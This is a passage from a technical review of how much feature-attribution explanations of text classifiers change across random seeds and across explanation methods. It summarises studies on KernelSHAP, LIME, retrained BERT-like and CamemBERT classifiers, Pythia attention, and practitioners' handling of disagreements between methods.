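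Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, put the same point as a formula. Let $R$ be a feature's score, $\Theta$ the trained model and $\Xi$ the explainer's random draw, independent of the model. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\Theta\big(\mathbb{E}_\Xi[R \mid \Theta]\big)}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\Theta\big[\mathrm{Var}_\Xi(R \mid \Theta)\big]}_{\text{explainer}}.$$

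The first term measures how much the score differs between models after averaging over many explainer draws. The second measures how much the score varies between explainer draws for one model. In their work on electrical signals, Chen and colleagues pair each sampled model with a single draw of LIME. They note that this estimates the sum of the two terms but not each term separately.

Fixing one seed and varying the other comes close to measuring these parts, with one complication. The total variance has a third component, $\sigma_I^2$, for effects that depend on the particular combination of model and draw, as in the last row of the table. Averaged over the choice of what to hold fixed, the comparisons capture the following:

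| Comparison | Variance it captures |
|---|---|
| Same model, new explainer seeds | $\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_I^2$ |
| Same explainer seed, new models | $\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_I^2$ |
| Everything new | $\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_E^2 + \sigma_I^2$ |

Fixing the explainer's seed does not remove its sampling error. LIME with a fixed seed deletes the same words for both classifiers, but the resulting scores may misrepresent one classifier and not the other. Averaging each classifier's scores over many explainer seeds, or using a method without random steps, gives a cleaner comparison.

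The formula also applies to masks, because a mask's entries are numbers. The stability index of Nogueira and colleagues is based on the variance of those entries, so an index of 0.44 leaves 0.56 to divide between the model and the explainer. For example, the model might account for 0.20 and the explainer for 0.36.

Seeds are a good thing to vary because there is no reason to prefer one over another, as *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) argues for text classifiers. If two learning rates lead to different explanations, someone can argue that one of the rates was a poor choice, but they can't argue this about a seed.

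### One text classifier, explained five times

*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) gives direct evidence on how much of the disagreement comes from the explainer when the input is text. The study ran KernelSHAP, a common way to approximate SHAP scores, with five seeds on already trained BERT classifiers. Like LIME, KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for randomly altered copies of the text. The inputs were 500 restaurant reviews from Yelp and 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

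| Altered copies per text | Shared of top 5, Yelp | Shared of top 10, Yelp | Shared of top 10, MNLI | Seconds per Yelp review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.43 | 1.45 | 3.41 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 1.09 | 2.47 | 4.37 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.45 | 4.38 | 6.09 | 33.4 |
| 8,000 | 3.73 | 6.93 | 7.74 | 123.3 |

With 200 copies, a typical number in published work, two runs on the same classifier and review share only about a quarter of their top ten tokens. For a 100-token review, this gives a kappa of 0.16, which rises to 0.66 with 8,000 copies. Overlap is higher on MNLI partly because its texts are shorter, so more of the top tokens match by chance.

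Yang and colleagues suggest that text is hard for this method because a single word or short phrase can decide the label. An accurate estimate needs copies that include each such phrase, and a copy of a long text is less likely to include any given phrase. Stability had already fallen substantially at 20 tokens.

They also trained an explainer, which brings their work closer to the generators of selective rationalization. They computed scores for thousands of texts with a slower, more stable method, then trained a second BERT to predict those scores from the text alone. The trained explainer does no sampling, so it always returns the same scores for the same text, but those scores depend on the random seed used in training. Scores from explainers trained on the same data with different seeds had an average Spearman correlation of 0.77 on MNLI and 0.76 on Yelp.

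Yang and colleagues conclude that random initialization does not affect the outputs. That seems too strong, since explainers whose scores correlate at 0.77 can still differ considerably in their top tokens, and they report no top-10 overlap for this experiment. On MNLI, the trained explainer's correlation with the reference scores was only 0.42, so the explainers resembled each other more than they resembled the scores they had learned to predict.

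### SHAP on four tables of data

Hwang and colleagues ran both comparisons, on tabular data rather than text. The model seed controls training and model selection, and the explainer seed determines which 100 background rows SHAP uses. For each source of disagreement they used five runs, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare for each person in the test data. They repeated this for five kinds of model, from decision trees to a neural network called FT-Transformer.

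| Dataset | Rows | Features | Source of more disagreement | Pairs with a different top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | Model, generally | 30% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | Model, generally | 28% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | Explainer | 49% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | Explainer | 24% |

The last column is for an FT-Transformer that stays fixed while the explainer's seed changes. The column before it summarises graphs of pairwise distances for all five kinds of model. This summary has exceptions for some of them on the two small datasets.

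Hwang and colleagues find the pattern consistent with training that is less stable when data is scarce. The explainer may also contribute, because SHAP's background samples vary less on the small datasets. Two random backgrounds of 100 rows share about 32 rows when the training set has 313, as for Diabetes, but almost none when it has 36,000. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of size from that of their other differences, and Hwang and colleagues don't claim that size is the cause.

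To judge whether a distance is large, they compare it with two null models. For rankings they use the Mallows model, which generates noisy copies of one shared ranking. Each additional pair of features in the wrong order multiplies a copy's probability by $q$. They try values of $q$ from 0.3 to 0.5 and take the smallest average distance between copies as the threshold. The exact threshold matters little for the top three features, because the Jaccard distance between two sets of three (the fraction of their combined features that they don't share) can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. The threshold for German Credit is 0.298, so any difference between the sets exceeds it, and the table can give the results as plain frequencies. For comparison, two random rankings of eight features would differ in their top three 98% of the time.

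On Give Me Some Credit, between 23% and 42% of pairs for the decision tree and the two neural networks were further apart than the threshold, as measured by rank-biased overlap.

To compare the sizes of the scores, they measure Euclidean distance and set a threshold using a Dirichlet model, which spreads a total importance of 0.4 over the features at random, with most of it expected to go to a leading third of them. Practically no pair exceeded this threshold on any dataset. The loan applicant in their opening example had third and fourth highest median scores of 0.042 and 0.038. Swapping them changes the top three features but moves the explanation by a distance of only 0.006, while the threshold for this dataset works out at about 0.13.

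However, the two thresholds differ in strictness. The Dirichlet model gives all the leading features the same expected share, so two draws rank them alike only by chance, whereas Mallows copies stay close to a common order. This choice of models explains some of the contrast between the measures. Simple counts avoid the problem. On Give Me Some Credit, 43% of pairs had different features in first place, compared with 4% on German Credit and 6% on Diabetes.

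That loan applicant is also an extreme case. Only 0.2% of simulated sets of five rankings disagreed as much as the applicant's five runs did. For the median applicant, 68% of simulated sets disagreed as much as the actual runs, and three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

Explanations can be unstable even when the model's prediction is confident. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions, with a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, with borderline ones, between 0.4 and 0.6. The borderline group generally had larger distances, but the top features also changed for confident predictions, which on Give Me Some Credit were less stable than borderline ones for several kinds of model. This may be because many features have similarly small scores in these cases, so a slight fluctuation is enough to reorder them.

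More background data makes the runs agree more. On Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 rows instead of 100 reduced the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. Summarising the data by clustering made the runs agree much more closely, but 78% to 90% of the resulting explanations on the same dataset had a different top three from the explanation obtained with the full training set as background.

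The explainer seed did not control SHAP's random choice of which subsets of features to treat as known. With ten features or fewer, the budget covered every subset. German Credit has 65,536 subsets and the budget was 1,024, and the software's seed for choosing among them had no effect. Even with all training rows as background, 9% to 13% of pairs for the neural networks on German Credit had different top threes. This sampling may also have inflated the model's share on German Credit, so Diabetes is the cleaner of the two small examples. The experiment did not vary both seeds together in a full grid, so it can't estimate their combined effect $\sigma_I^2$.

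Their most relevant result for text may come from an additional test on heart data with 278 features, about as many as a long review has tokens. With the model fixed, 78% to 84% of pairs differed in their top three features.

### Which part of training matters?

A model's random seed usually affects several things at once. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports that changing one of them, the initial weights, could produce vastly different explanations for models that predict whether students will pass a course. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compares the initial weights with two other sources of randomness, the order of the training data and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

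Their starting point is the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about equally well on a task. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the name into the field in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a pool $F$ of trained models whose best member has accuracy $\mathrm{Acc}^*$, the set at tolerance $\epsilon$ is

$$R_\epsilon = \{f \in F : \mathrm{Acc}(f) \ge \mathrm{Acc}^* - \epsilon\}.$$

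Two models that are each right 86% of the time can give different labels to as many as 28% of inputs, if they make their mistakes on different ones. The inputs they label the same way are the interesting ones for comparing explanations, because there the models can differ only in what they base the label on.

Apicella and colleagues trained 100 networks for each of the three sources of variation, holding the other two fixed, and another 100 with all three varying. They repeated this on three tabular datasets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms) and two image datasets (Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They then took pairs of networks from the Rashomon set that predicted the same class for an input, and computed the fraction of top features each pair shared, using the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25%. The disagreement they measured with gradients and integrated gradients, two of their four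 attribution methods, comes from the models alone.

They plot the overlaps but don't tabulate them, and they describe the order in words. The accuracies below are for the spoken letters at one setting, with standard deviations across networks. The other columns summarise the tabular datasets.

| What varies | Accuracy | Size of Rashomon set | Overlap of top features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 86.2% ± 1.6 | Usually smallest | Generally low |
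| Data order | 86.4% ± 1.2 | Usually largest | Generally higher |
| Dropout | 86.3% ± 0.9 | Usually second | Generally higher |
| All three | 86.4% ± 1.5 | Close to initial weights | Generally low |

The average accuracies are almost identical, so they don't show that one source of randomness changes the explanations more than the others.

The larger Rashomon sets have the higher overlap. This is possible because a set's size is the number of networks that are accurate enough, regardless of how much they differ. A hundred copies of one network, for example, would form the largest possible set and agree perfectly. Training from new initial weights spreads out the networks' accuracies, so fewer come within the tolerance of the best one, and those that do are less alike.

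On the image datasets the sources differed much less. Raising the tolerance admitted more networks but hardly changed the overlap. Apicella and colleagues suggest that incidental agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% is about 307 values instead of a handful. That can't explain a higher average, because the average overlap by chance depends on the share of features selected, not on how many there are. Having more features only makes the overlap vary less from pair to pair. The image and tabular experiments also used different kinds of network, so it's unclear why their results differ.

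This design limits how far the three sources can be ranked, because Apicella and colleagues used only one seed for each source they held fixed. For instance, all the networks that differ in data order started from the same initial weights. Data order might matter more or less with other initial weights, and testing this would require repeating the comparison with several sets of them.

In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to models that explain a car's actions in traffic scenes. With a tolerance of 5%, all 100 tree-based models qualified, but only 32 of the 116 neural networks did. They report significant disagreement between explanations and suggest that it is inherent in the problem. But their runs varied several sources of randomness together, so we can't attribute the disagreement to any one of them.

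### What a version for text would need

Neither Hwang and colleagues nor Apicella and colleagues used text, so their results may not apply to text classifiers. The most important difference is where the initial weights come from. Text classifiers usually start from a language model already trained on a large body of text, which is then trained further on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 classifiers per task this way. Their seed changed the data order, dropout and the initial weights of the final classification layer, but the layers below it always started with the same weights. The initial weights, which mattered most in the tabular experiments, therefore varied only in a small part of the network. To vary them fully, a study would need language models trained from different seeds, such as the 25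 copies of BERT in *The MultiBERTs*.

Other parts of Loncour and colleagues' design would suit a crossed experiment well. They kept only classifiers whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and only texts that all of these classifiers labeled the same way. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network. This method involves no sampling, so it measures how much of the disagreement comes from the model without adding random variation from the explainer.

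A full grid would add a sampling explainer such as LIME or KernelSHAP. The study would have to fix how texts are split into tokens, how many tokens each mask contains, how many altered copies are used and which token replaces a hidden word. Five classifiers and five explainer seeds give 25 masks per text and 300 pairs of masks, of which 50 share a classifier, 50 share an explainer seed and 200 share neither. If pairs that share a classifier agree no better than pairs that share neither, the explainer's noise hides whatever the classifiers have in common. If they agree perfectly, all the disagreement comes from the classifiers. At the speed that Yang and colleagues measured for 2,000 altered copies, 500 reviews would take about 116 hours on one graphics processor, which most research groups could manage.

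Selective rationalization needs a different experiment, because the predictor normally learns together with the generator. A researcher could train one predictor on randomly masked texts, freeze it, and train several generators against it from different seeds. Any differences between their masks would come from the generators alone. Retraining both networks together would then show how much more the masks change when each predictor can adapt to its own generator.

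## How much do the important tokens change when a text classifier is retrained?

Researchers noticed that seeds affect text explanations before BERT became the usual starting point for classifiers. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (Madhyastha and Jain, 2019) trained convolutional and recurrent networks from ten seeds each, on texts ranging from single sentences of film reviews to hospital notes. It compared the top 20% of tokens according to LIME, gradients and attention (the weights with which a network combines information from its tokens). On average, 40–60% of the most important tokens differed between seeds. The paper doesn't specify whether this is a share of each set or a Jaccard distance, the measure in its graphs. Kappa lies between 0.25 and 0.50 if it is a share, and between 0.46 and 0.69 if it is a Jaccard distance. Attention differed least on the film sentences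 and most on notes about diabetes, which average 1,858 tokens.

### Two classifiers on one pretrained encoder

Zafar and colleagues studied the same question in classifiers built on pretrained language models. The pretrained part, called the encoder, turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects the token's context, and a few new layers on top turn those numbers into a label. The encoders were BERT, RoBERTa and their smaller versions, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa. Three of the tasks were to judge the sentiment of financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews, and full film reviews. The fourth was to name a person's profession from a short biography. For each of the 16 combinations of encoder and task, the researchers trained two classifiers that differed only in the random initial weights of the layers on top.

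The two classifiers in a pair gave the same label to 88–98% of the test texts. Zafar and colleagues compared explanations only on texts where the labels matched, and explained at most 1,000 texts per task. One of their four attribution methods, SmoothGrad, averages gradients over several copies of the input with random noise added. The table shows the Jaccard overlap of the top 25% of tokens, averaged over the 16 combinations. The last two columns come from a separate test against a classifier with untrained top layers.

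| Method | Retrained: Jaccard | Lowest and highest combination | Retrained: kappa (approx.) | Untrained: Jaccard | Untrained: kappa (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.68 | 0.47–0.81 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.45–0.81 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.35–0.82 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.50–0.75 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The kappa values are conversions from the published averages. For gradients, a Jaccard overlap of 0.68 corresponds to a shared fraction of 0.81 and, at a density of 25%, a kappa of 0.75. The conversion curve flattens as the overlap grows, so converting an average overlap probably gives a kappa slightly above the true average.

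Individual sentences can differ widely from the average of 0.68. Both classifiers in one pair labelled a film sentence containing "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive. According to gradients, the six most important tokens for one classifier were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". For the other, they were "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and the two pieces into which the encoder splits "deftly". The sets share only "at" and "yarn", a Jaccard overlap of 0.20. On another sentence from the same task, the same two classifiers had identical top five tokens.

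The choice of encoder affected overlap more than the choice of attribution method. With all four methods, overlap averaged over the tasks was highest for DistilBERT and lowest for RoBERTa. For integrated gradients, these averages were 0.74 and 0.40, whereas the four methods' averages over all combinations of encoder and task differed by at most 0.12. Each combination has only one pair of classifiers, so an unlucky seed could explain any single low value. Unlucky seeds are less likely to explain a pattern across four tasks, though four is still a small number.

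Random sampling may explain some of the disagreement for SHAP and SmoothGrad, but not for the other two methods. Zafar and colleagues suggest that one cause is redundancy, since several words in a review may support the same label.

### Why only SHAP clearly passes the untrained test

For the second test, Zafar and colleagues took the first classifier of each pair, gave its top layers new random weights and left its encoder unchanged. An explanation that depends on what the classifier has learned should now look different, but the gradient explanations hardly did. In 14 of the 16 combinations, their overlap with the untrained classifier was within 0.10 of their overlap with the retrained one. This was true of 12 combinations for SmoothGrad, 7 for integrated gradients and none for SHAP.

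SHAP's overlap with the retrained classifier was at least 0.25 higher than with the untrained one in 15 combinations. The exception was RoBERTa on full film reviews, where the overlap was 0.85 with the untrained classifier and 0.50 with the retrained one. That untrained classifier seems to have given every review the same label, so the comparison means little. The paper's text attributes this fault to DistilBERT, but the odd numbers are in RoBERTa's column. Without this case, SHAP's average overlap with untrained classifiers falls from 0.29 to 0.25, not very far above the 0.14 expected by chance.

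The word "untrained" is misleading because the encoder kept everything it had learned. Full film reviews are half positive and half negative, so random guessing would be right about half of the time, but the untrained DistilBERT classifier was right 20% of the time. That takes as much information as being right 80% of the time. The encoder already separated positive reviews from negative ones, and the random layers happened to attach the labels the wrong way round.

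This may explain why the methods behave so differently. Suppose the random layers exactly reversed the trained classifier's predictions. Every gradient would point in the opposite direction but have the same length. Zafar and colleagues rank tokens by length in all three gradient-based methods, because this usually gave better results in their fidelity test, so the top 25% would not change. SHAP scores are signed, so the token that had counted most for the label would count most against it and drop from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The results on single film sentences fit this account. Three of the four untrained classifiers there were right only 21–30% of the time, and their SHAP overlaps with the trained classifiers were 0.14 to 0.23. The fourth happened to attach the labels mostly the right way round. It was right 80% of the time and had an overlap of 0.33.

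Random layers will rarely produce an exact reversal, but a weaker version of the argument holds without one. If changing a token strongly affects the encoder's output in many directions, the gradient with respect to that token will be large for almost any layers on top of the encoder.

The untrained classifier can also share more weights with the first classifier than the retrained one does. Zafar and colleagues either froze the encoder or trained its last two layers together with the new ones, whichever worked better. Where they trained those two layers, the retrained classifier has its own version of them, while the untrained classifier has the first classifier's. This makes the result for gradients less damning than it looks, but it also makes the 0.68 less reassuring, since much of that agreement may come from the shared encoder and not from anything the two classifiers learned about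 the task. SHAP's 0.65 is better evidence of shared learning because its baseline is much lower. A test with a randomly initialised encoder would be more conclusive, and Zafar and colleagues list it as future work.

### Two hundred seeds on French news

*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, first published in French in 2023, trained a classifier from many more seeds (200) on a single task, telling news from opinion in 10,000 articles by the Belgian broadcaster RTBF. The classifier was based on CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa, and here training changed the whole encoder. The study explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation.

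Accuracy on 1,000 test articles ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. With a spread like that, someone could dismiss a deviant explanation as the product of a worse model. The study therefore restricts the comparison in two ways. Models count as statistically equivalent if the best accuracy $a$ and the worst accuracy $b$ among them do not differ significantly, which means that

$$z = \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}}, \qquad \bar p = \frac{a+b}{2},$$

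is below 1.96 for $n$ test texts. The 100 most accurate models range from 95.4% to 96.6%, which gives $z = 1.94$, just inside the limit. An input is concordant if all the models under comparison give it the same label. Equivalence depends on the size of the test set, since with more test articles the same 100 models might no longer qualify.

The study then measured how strongly the relevance scores of different models correlate on two news passages of about 50 tokens each. Identical explanations would have a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones would have a correlation of 0.

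| Models compared | Passage 1 | Passage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 100 most accurate | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 100 closest in accuracy | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 50 most accurate | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 50 closest in accuracy | 0.12 | 0.34 |

These correlations are low, and choosing models by accuracy barely changes them. They differ more between the two passages than between any groups of models, but two passages are too few to show which value is more typical of the corpus.

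A comparison of three models suggests that a low average correlation can reflect more than small fluctuations around a common explanation. All three correctly labelled a report about a parliamentary motion as news. Two of them relied mainly on punctuation, quotation marks, conjunctions and the first words of clauses. The third gave more weight to nouns for political actors, such as the words for "parties", "government" and "European Union". A reader would see two different explanations of why the text is news, one based on style and the other on subject matter.

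The study compared CamemBERT with a much simpler classifier, a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features such as the share of adjectives, numbers and first-person pronouns. Training this model on the same data always gives the same solution, so its explanations do not depend on the seed. Its accuracy was 88.9%. Adding nine features based on patterns in CamemBERT's explanations raised this to 89.6%, which is not a significant gain. On articles from another newspaper, *Le Soir*, the same addition raised accuracy significantly, from 76.8% to 80.6%, while the best CamemBERT model reached 90.5%. The logistic regression was therefore about six to eight percentage points less accurate than CamemBERT on the original corpus and about ten points less accurate on the new one. Its explanations are also stable only under a new seed, because different training articles would still give it different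 weights.

### Signal, noise and agreement with the average

In later work the group looked for a single number to summarise the stability of many explanations. Let $a_{s,w}$ be the relevance that the model with seed $s$ gives to word $w$. An early proposal was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathrm{mean}_s\, a_{s,w}\big)}{\mathrm{mean}_w\big(\mathrm{Var}_s\, a_{s,w}\big)}.$$

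The numerator (the signal) measures how clearly the average explanation separates some words from others, and the denominator (the noise) measures how much a word's score varies from seed to seed.

Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert point out in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* that this signal-to-noise ratio can fail to reflect disagreement between models about which words matter more. If two models give the words in a four-word text scores of (2, 3, 4, 5) and (0, 1, 2, 3), they rank the words identically. If the scores are (2, 1, 4, 3) and (0, 3, 2, 5), they rank them differently. In both cases the average is (1, 2, 3, 4) and every word's score varies by the same amount, so the ratio is the same. But the correlation between the two models' scores is 1 in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

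They now prefer to correlate each explanation with the average of the others. The resulting values look higher than correlations between pairs of models, because averaging removes much of the noise from one side of the comparison. If every two models correlate at $r$, one model's correlation with the average of $k$ others is

$$R_k = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)r}},$$

provided that the scores have the same spread in every model. With 99 others, the pairwise correlations of 0.15 and 0.42 on the French passages would become about 0.38 and 0.64. Someone who sees one model's explanation and wonders what another model would have given needs the pairwise figure.

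Bogaert and colleagues also compared the fully trained classifiers with versions that keep the encoder frozen and train only the layers on top. On a 51-word text, they took the seven most relevant words from each of 100 models. With the frozen encoder, all 100 sets drew on just 10 different words. Any two of these sets must therefore share at least four words, and the average pair must share at least 4.9, so the average kappa is at least 0.65. When the encoder was also trained, most of the 51 words appeared in at least one model's top seven. Much of the disagreement therefore arises when training changes the encoder. This may be one reason Zafar and colleagues, who trained at most two encoder layers, found fairly high overlap.

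### When a single word decides the label

Loncour and colleagues tested relevance propagation on a task with a known answer, and the models' explanations agreed almost perfectly, so the method is not simply erratic. They generated 10,000 ten-word sentences in which one class always contained the name "John" and the other always contained "James" in its place. All 100 models they compared classified every test sentence correctly, and their explanations gave high relevance only to the name. Shuffling the words of every sentence before training lowered the agreement slightly, but the drop was significant for nearly all of the 80 texts.

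They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The models still made no mistakes. But this kind of explanation can only give relevance to words that are in the text, so it could not give any to the missing "John". The correlation with the average explanation fell to about 0.7 for this class, which corresponds to a pairwise correlation of about 0.5.

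That agreement may seem surprisingly high for texts in which no word indicates the answer. On average, the most relevant words were at the beginning and end of the sentence and next to the replaced word, so some of the remaining agreement seems to reflect a shared bias toward certain positions.

On real texts, models that separated astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts gave more stable explanations than models that separated news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues think this is because a few technical terms often identify an abstract's field, whereas recognizing opinion depends more on how words relate to each other. The models' accuracy, 99.8% on abstracts and about 96% on news and opinion, fits this explanation. But the abstracts were also shorter, and they were in English rather than French, with a different encoder for each language, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

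### Test questions and speech

Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, retrained their models because they wanted to use the explanations. Differential item functioning (DIF) means that a test question is easier for one group of students than for another group of equal ability. Maeda and Lu trained DeBERTa, another encoder, to predict DIF between girls and boys from the text of about 42,000 school test questions, and used SHAP to find the words behind each prediction. One version of the model predicts the size of the difference, and the other predicts the probability of each category. They trained each version from two seeds.

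The models explained 33% of the variance in the first version and 31% in the second, regardless of the seed. The SHAP values of individual tokens correlated between seeds at 0.66 in the first version and 0.60 in the second. Most tokens had values near zero, so these correlations depend heavily on the few tokens with extreme values. Those are also the tokens that matter most to a researcher who wants to flag problematic words.

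Maeda and Lu also report reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.75 for the average of two models rather than a single model. These come from the Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between seeds. Reversing the formula gives the correlations for the other groups in the study. For six further comparisons, such as English learners with other students, reliabilities of 0.61 to 0.75 correspond to correlations of about 0.44 to 0.60. For Native American and white students, the correlation is only about 0.12. That model was trained on 4,682 questions and explained 4% of the variance, so there was little signal to reproduce across seeds.

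*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found a similar pattern in speech classifiers when comparing pairs of training runs on the same recordings. The models agreed on the vast majority of labels, but their attributions generally showed quite low agreement, reaching acceptable levels in only a few conditions.

### Attention across pretraining seeds

In all the studies of BERT-like classifiers above, both models in a pair start from the same pretrained encoder. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, instead compared models that differ from the first step of pretraining. They used ten seeds of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, which gives 225 same-size pairs.

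Each token's score is the total attention it receives from all later positions and all parts of the model, weighted by the size of what each part passes on. Ranking the tokens by this score and then removing the effect of position gave an average correlation of 0.82 between two seeds, compared with almost 0 when the models had read different documents. Larger models agreed more. The correlation between one model and the average of the other nine was 0.78 at the smallest size and 0.94 at the largest. At the largest size, the correlation between pairs was 0.90, from which the formula for $R_k$ also predicts 0.94.

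Agreement was higher in these comparisons than in most of the classifier studies, even though every initial weight changed. Independently trained models may still base a given prediction on different tokens. A language model of this kind predicts the next token at every position, and the measure averages over all those positions, so it doesn't describe any single prediction. Attention also shows only how strongly a position draws on a token, not how the model later uses the information. Two classifiers could give the same attention to "breakfast" in a hotel review even if the word changed only one classifier's label.

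Maiorca and colleagues compared attention with influence, which they measure by how much small changes to a token's representation change the model's outputs. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation between the two was 0.64. This measure of influence also covers all next-token predictions in the document. In a comparison of 16 models from six families, the correlation between two models was 0.77 for attention (without the weighting), 0.63 for the length of gradients and 0.48 for gradients multiplied by the input. Agreement on attention therefore seems to overstate agreement on influence, although the models in these pairs differ in more than their seeds.

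Among 26 pairs of models that split text into the same tokens, those with more similar next-token scores also agreed more on the influence of input tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.88 for the size of the influence. In a related result, Maiorca and colleagues prove that input tokens must have similar influence in two models that give nearly the same scores to every possible next token, even after small changes to the input. This holds for models that respond smoothly to small changes, under some conditions on how predictions depend on earlier tokens. Agreement on labels alone does not meet the conditions for this result.

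### The measurements side by side

Only two studies, one by Madhyastha and Jain and one by Zafar and colleagues, report overlap between sets of top tokens. The correlations use every token's score and cannot be converted into kappa. Correlations with an average are also higher than correlations between pairs. None of the studies retrained a classifier built on a large decoder-only model like those behind current chatbots.

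| Model and task | What varied | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and recurrent networks, several tasks | Training seed (10) | Share of most important tokens that differ | 40–60% |
| BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions, four tasks | Initial weights of the top layers (2) | Jaccard overlap of top 25% | 0.56–0.68 by method; single combinations 0.35–0.82 |
| CamemBERT, news or opinion | Top-layer weights, data order and dropout (100 most accurate of 200) | Pairwise correlation of relevance, two passages | 0.15 and 0.42 |
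| CamemBERT with frozen encoder, same task | Same sources (100) | Different words in all top sevens, one text | 10 of 51 |
| RoBERTa, one decisive name | Same sources (100) | Correlation with average explanation | Close to 1 |
| RoBERTa, class without a decisive word | Same sources | Correlation with average explanation | About 0.7 |
| DeBERTa, test questions (girls and boys) | Training seed (2) | Pairwise correlation of SHAP values | 0.60 and 0.66 |
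| Pythia, next-token prediction | Pretraining seed (10 at each of 5 sizes) | Pairwise rank correlation of attention received | 0.82 |

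## How much do different explanation methods agree about the same model?

A user can also get a second explanation by applying a different method to the same classifier. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem and set out to measure it.

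### Six methods on four datasets

The study compared LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the input value it belongs to. Two of the four datasets are tables (COMPAS, with seven facts about each criminal defendant, and German Credit), and one is a set of photographs. The fourth is AG News, a set of short news texts that a recurrent network was trained to sort into four topics. The network classified 91% of the 7,600 test texts correctly.

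Four of the six measures use only the top $k$ features from each method. Feature agreement is the fraction of these features that the two methods share. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if both methods give it the same rank, sign agreement only if they give it the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both rank and sign match. The other two measures compare the order of all features.

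On AG News, with $k = 11$, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues interpret this as disagreement on over 90% of the top tokens, but rank agreement is a very strict measure. If two methods order the tokens identically except that one puts an extra token first, every shared token is one rank off and rank agreement is 0, although the methods share 10 of their top 11 tokens. Random rankings of a text of average length here (44 tokens) would score about 0.02.

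Disagreement looks less severe when measured by the shared fraction. Gradients and gradient × input, one of the pairs that agreed more, had a feature agreement of 0.61, which corresponds to a kappa of just under 0.5 for a text of average length. The rank correlation over all tokens was 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods, and 0.2 to 0.4 between KernelSHAP and the others.

KernelSHAP may disagree with other methods partly because its own results vary from run to run. Krishna and colleagues used 500 altered copies of each text, but Yang and colleagues found that even with 2,000 copies, KernelSHAP runs differed in many of their top tokens. Krishna and colleagues checked that more copies would not change the scores much, but they measured the change as a distance between lists of scores. That distance can be tiny even when the top features change, as it was for Hwang and colleagues'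 loan applicant.

The methods generally disagreed less on the tables, partly because they have fewer features to choose from there. With $k = 5$ on COMPAS, two methods must share at least three of their five features, and random choice would give a feature agreement of 0.71. The order of the features still varied a lot. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for some defendants.

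On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, had a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

### What practitioners do when methods conflict

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. The participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how common disagreement is, because Krishna and colleagues picked the examples to cover various levels of agreement. When explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7.0% of the time.

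About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently its paper came out. In another third, they said one explanation matched their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility and weak evidence of faithfulness. In 23% of cases, they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

Krishna and colleagues also report that 12 of 14 people (86%) either used an arbitrary rule of thumb to resolve disagreements in their daily work or had no way to resolve them. Seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and the other two said they would measure which explanation was more faithful.

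### Letting the scores decide how many tokens to compare

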